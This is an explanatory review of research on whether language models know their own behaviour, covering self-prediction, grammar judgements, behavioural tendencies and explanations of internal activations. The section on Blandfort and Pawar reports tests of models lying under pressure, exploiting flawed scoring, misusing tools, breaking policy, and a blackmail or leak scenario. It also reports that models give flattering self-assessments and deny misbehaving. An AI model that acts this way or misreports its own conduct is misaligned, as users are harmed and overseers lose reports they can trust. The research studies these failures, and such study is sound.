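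As with the simulated gamble, a model can simulate itself without representing itself or its tendencies. Singh and colleagues therefore count self-simulation as privileged access but not as introspection in their strong sense. Lindsey similarly accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, but doesn't think the results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

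### Comparing a model with its near twins

If a model predicts itself by running its own weights, a second model with nearly the same weights should predict it nearly as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, included similarity between models in their test. They studied 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training them further. Some of the models had been trained in the same way from different random starting points.

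They measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure was

log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a sentence. If the first sentence is ten times as probable as the second, the difference is about 2.3, using natural logarithms. For the other measure, they asked questions such as which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of the two answers. A model with privileged access should give answers that match its own direct preferences better than they match a near twin's.

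The models did well at grammar on both measures, but a model's answers correlated only weakly with its direct preferences (at most 0.25). Its answers matched its own preferences no better than those of a nearly identical model, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models. The researchers then repeated the test for word prediction, using passages from Wikipedia, news articles, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. Once they accounted for similarity between models, being the same model gave no further advantage.

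This shows that a model's statements about grammar are a poor measure of the knowledge it uses when it writes. It is weaker evidence about self-knowledge because the questions were about English. A model asked which sentence is better can answer from what it has read about grammar, without considering which one it would be more likely to write. The experiment still reveals a gap in Binder and colleagues' work, which compared models from different families and did not test whether a closely related model would have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

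### Knowledge of AI assistants in general

Most people who ask a model about itself want to know how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar tested this kind of self-knowledge in 2026 with nine evaluations. Six covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to a user's objections, exploiting a badly designed scoring system, lying under pressure and misusing tools under pressure. Two more cast the model as an airline agent and measured how often it broke company policy and how often it passed a customer on to a human. The last threatened the model's goals in a scenario where it could blackmail someone, leak documents or let someone die.

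Six of the twelve model entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation compares a model's behaviour under several conditions. To measure how easily a model gives in to a user, for example, the researchers asked it 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 school and university subjects. Whenever it answered correctly, a user insisted on a different option. If the model abandoned 10% of its correct answers in geography and 40% in law, a good prediction would be higher for law. The researchers therefore measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates across conditions, and a model that predicted the same rate everywhere scored zero.

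The table shows the average correlations, depending on what the predictor received and whose behaviour the question was about.

| Information given | The model, about itself | The same model, about AI agents in general | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, about the model) |
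| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models, about themselves) |

Plain self-reports barely predicted a model's behaviour. Showing the model the exact items helped, but asking it the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself worked just as well. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour better than its own answers did. The best predictor was the average of the other models' measured behaviour, with a correlation of 0.53.

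The 0.35 overstates how well a single outsider would do, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers against each model's behaviour in turn. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The difference of 0.02 is weak evidence that a model predicts itself better than an outsider can.

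The generic question was also not a disguised question about the model. The original wording described the situation in the second person before asking about AI agents, so a model might have imagined its own response. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote both questions so that "you" did not appear in the instructions before the final question. With the exact items, the correlations were then 0.37 for the model itself and 0.38 for AI agents in general, on the conditions they used to develop the tests.

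### How much there was to know

A low correlation might only mean that the researchers measured the behaviour poorly, so they estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the measurement error. Suppose a model's true rates of giving in are around 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between subjects. A rate measured on 20 questions has a random error of about √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or 10 points. Only about half the variation in the measured rates is then real, and the ceiling is the square root of that share, about 0.70. A predictor with a correlation of 0.35 would have reached half the ceiling.

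Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where more than half the variation was noise, and cases where a model's behaviour never varied. In the remaining cases, self-predictions made with the exact items typically reached only 27% of the ceiling set by noise, so noise can't explain why they were weak.

Models might also behave so alike that each has little to know about itself that isn't true of the others. The other models' results accounted for about 96% of the reliably measurable variation in factual knowledge, but almost none of it in breaking airline policy. The lack of a self-advantage is therefore stronger evidence against self-knowledge on the airline task, where models differed greatly. But a model saw only the start of each airline conversation, so it may have failed because it could not predict how a long conversation would go.

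One result is consistent with some self-knowledge. Predictions made with the exact items still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with a model's own behaviour after the researchers controlled for the other models' behaviour. Part of this correlation could come from reading the items more carefully, which would help with predicting any model.

Larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. On four evaluations that all the models could take, the three larger models' plain self-reports were only 0.02 better than the smaller models', with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Where larger models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better, which suggests that they had a better general theory of AI assistants.

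### A flattering self

Asking a model about itself makes its answers more favorable, but not more specific to that model. On the six evaluations where high rates are harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates.

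Asking a model about itself seemed to invite a different kind of answer than asking it about a typical assistant. When asked about itself, a model often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave a rate of exactly zero. For a typical assistant, the same model estimated a frequency and sometimes explained why assistants give in to confident users. On the test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, they denied that they ever would, whichever condition the researchers described.

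If a model always denies that it would misbehave, its denials can't predict where it will, even if it has information that could. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether denial was hiding self-knowledge by asking models only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, so that a model could admit to a behaviour without naming it. The answers still predicted nothing. They conclude that a model's promise about its behaviour should not reassure anyone, and that asking about AI agents in general gives equally good predictions with less bias.

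### Training moves the target

Accurate self-prediction can be trained for single responses, so Blandfort and Pawar tried training it for general tendencies. They gave four models records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behaviour. They then asked each model about new kinds of behaviour, including how much more often it would endorse a behaviour when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". All four became better at predicting this gap.

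But the training also changed how the models answered the questions. A model may describe its old behaviour correctly and be wrong about its current behaviour, so researchers have to measure the behaviour again. In Gemma 4 31B, the gaps moved by about 5 percentage points on average, and its predictions fit its old and new behaviour almost equally well. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gaps moved by 27 points, and its predictions' correlations with its old and new behaviour differed by about 0.2. Blandfort and Pawar think Llama was partly describing its behaviour before the training.

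Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On the test of demographic bias, the fine-tuned models' self-reports improved. In most cases, predictions based only on other models' behaviour improved too, because the fine-tuned models had become more typical. Without checking for this, a researcher would have mistaken part of the improvement for self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict properties of their next response, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a smaller Qwen model's from 34.2% to 70.2%. The training hardly changed the models' knowledge of their general tendencies. For Llama, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for plain self-reports and from 0.45 to 0.50 for predictions with the exact items. Predicting one's response to a particular prompt therefore seems to be a different ability from knowing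 how one usually behaves.

### Explaining one's own computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the advantage extends to a model's internal workings. The researchers used interpretability methods to find correct explanations of a target model's computations, trained copies of several models to produce such explanations, and compared the results. Training changed the copies but not the target, so even the "self-explaining" model was, strictly, describing the model it had been before this training.

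One task was to describe what a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B represented. An explainer model received the direction as if it were a word in its input and had to give a description such as "city names". A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, although it was almost nine times as large as the 8B model.

In another task, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of", and asked the explainer whether and how Qwen's answer would change. After training, Qwen gave a completely correct prediction 64% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 54%. In the last task, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to say how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen was right 83% of the time and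 Llama 58%. Before training, Qwen was right about itself less than 10% of the time on either task.

Singh and colleagues object that this advantage follows from how the models are built, because a model's layers already use its own format, while an outsider must first learn to translate it. Li and colleagues' own results support the objection. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier version and one trained to follow instructions, each scored 77 on describing its directions, matching the model itself. When Li and colleagues first taught Llama 3.1 70B to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format, the larger model's score rose from 64 to 74. On whole activations, which are harder to describe than single directions, the conversion raised its score from 13 to 34, compared with 50 for the smaller model itself.

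The objection does not apply to the hint task, because the explainer received only text and had nothing to translate. Simulation is a better explanation there, since a copy of Qwen can process the question with and without the hint much as the original would.

### Why the results differ

Training explains some of the disagreement. Binder and colleagues and Li and colleagues found large advantages only after training models for the task. The two studies that measured models' reports of grammar and of their own tendencies without such training found almost none. But training does not guarantee an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how their answers would change if parts of a prompt changed. It then trained each model on the other's records, and these outsiders predicted the changes as well as the models themselves did.

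Training is not always necessary, either. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps another model predict its behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that saw only its inputs and outputs, even when the other models were stronger. Some models could draw on their earlier written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which does not reason this way. A model might explain itself well because it still holds the beliefs that led to its answer. An explanation such as "spiders aren't insects" could help an outsider predict related answers, even though it is about spiders, not the model.

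The gap also depends on the outsider. It was largest between unrelated models and shrank or disappeared when the outsider was a close relative, as simulation and a shared format predict. A gap produced by a self-model might persist even against a close relative, if the self-model represented this model in particular and how it differs from its relatives. Researchers could look for such a self-model by training two nearly identical models on records of one model's behavior, then testing how well each predicts that model on prompts where the two behave differently. The model could still beat its twin by simulating itself, so the test would also need questions that a single simulation can't answer.

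The length of the behaviour explains another part of the pattern. A model can compute the start of its response in one pass through its layers, but not a whole story or a long argument with an airline customer. A general tendency is even harder to predict, because simulating one choice gives a single answer, not a rate. Yet models had no clear self-advantage on Blandfort and Pawar's single-turn tests, even though they saw the exact items one at a time. The models may be able to simulate their responses but not do so unless trained to. Blandfort and Pawar suggest testing this by having a model write its answer to an item before using that answer to predict its behaviour.

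They also offer a deeper explanation for why training on single responses doesn't improve knowledge of tendencies. A property of the next response is already in the activations that produce it, so training only has to connect it to the report. How often the model does something across many situations may be only in the weights, as a disposition, with no activations that represent it. Fine-tuning could then teach a model facts about its behaviour, but could not give it access to a representation that doesn't exist. On this hypothesis, most of a model's tendencies are implicit, like the chess program's rule about its queen.

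That cannot be true of every tendency, because the direction that Wang and colleagues found for risk affected both a model's choices and its descriptions of itself. But researchers had deliberately trained that narrow tendency into the model. Tendencies that come from ordinary training, such as giving in to users more often on law than on geography, may have no such direction. Blandfort and Pawar did not examine activations, and they propose probing for a model's own rates as the next step. If a probe could read those rates from the model's activations more accurately than from a near twin's, the model would have the information but fail to report it.
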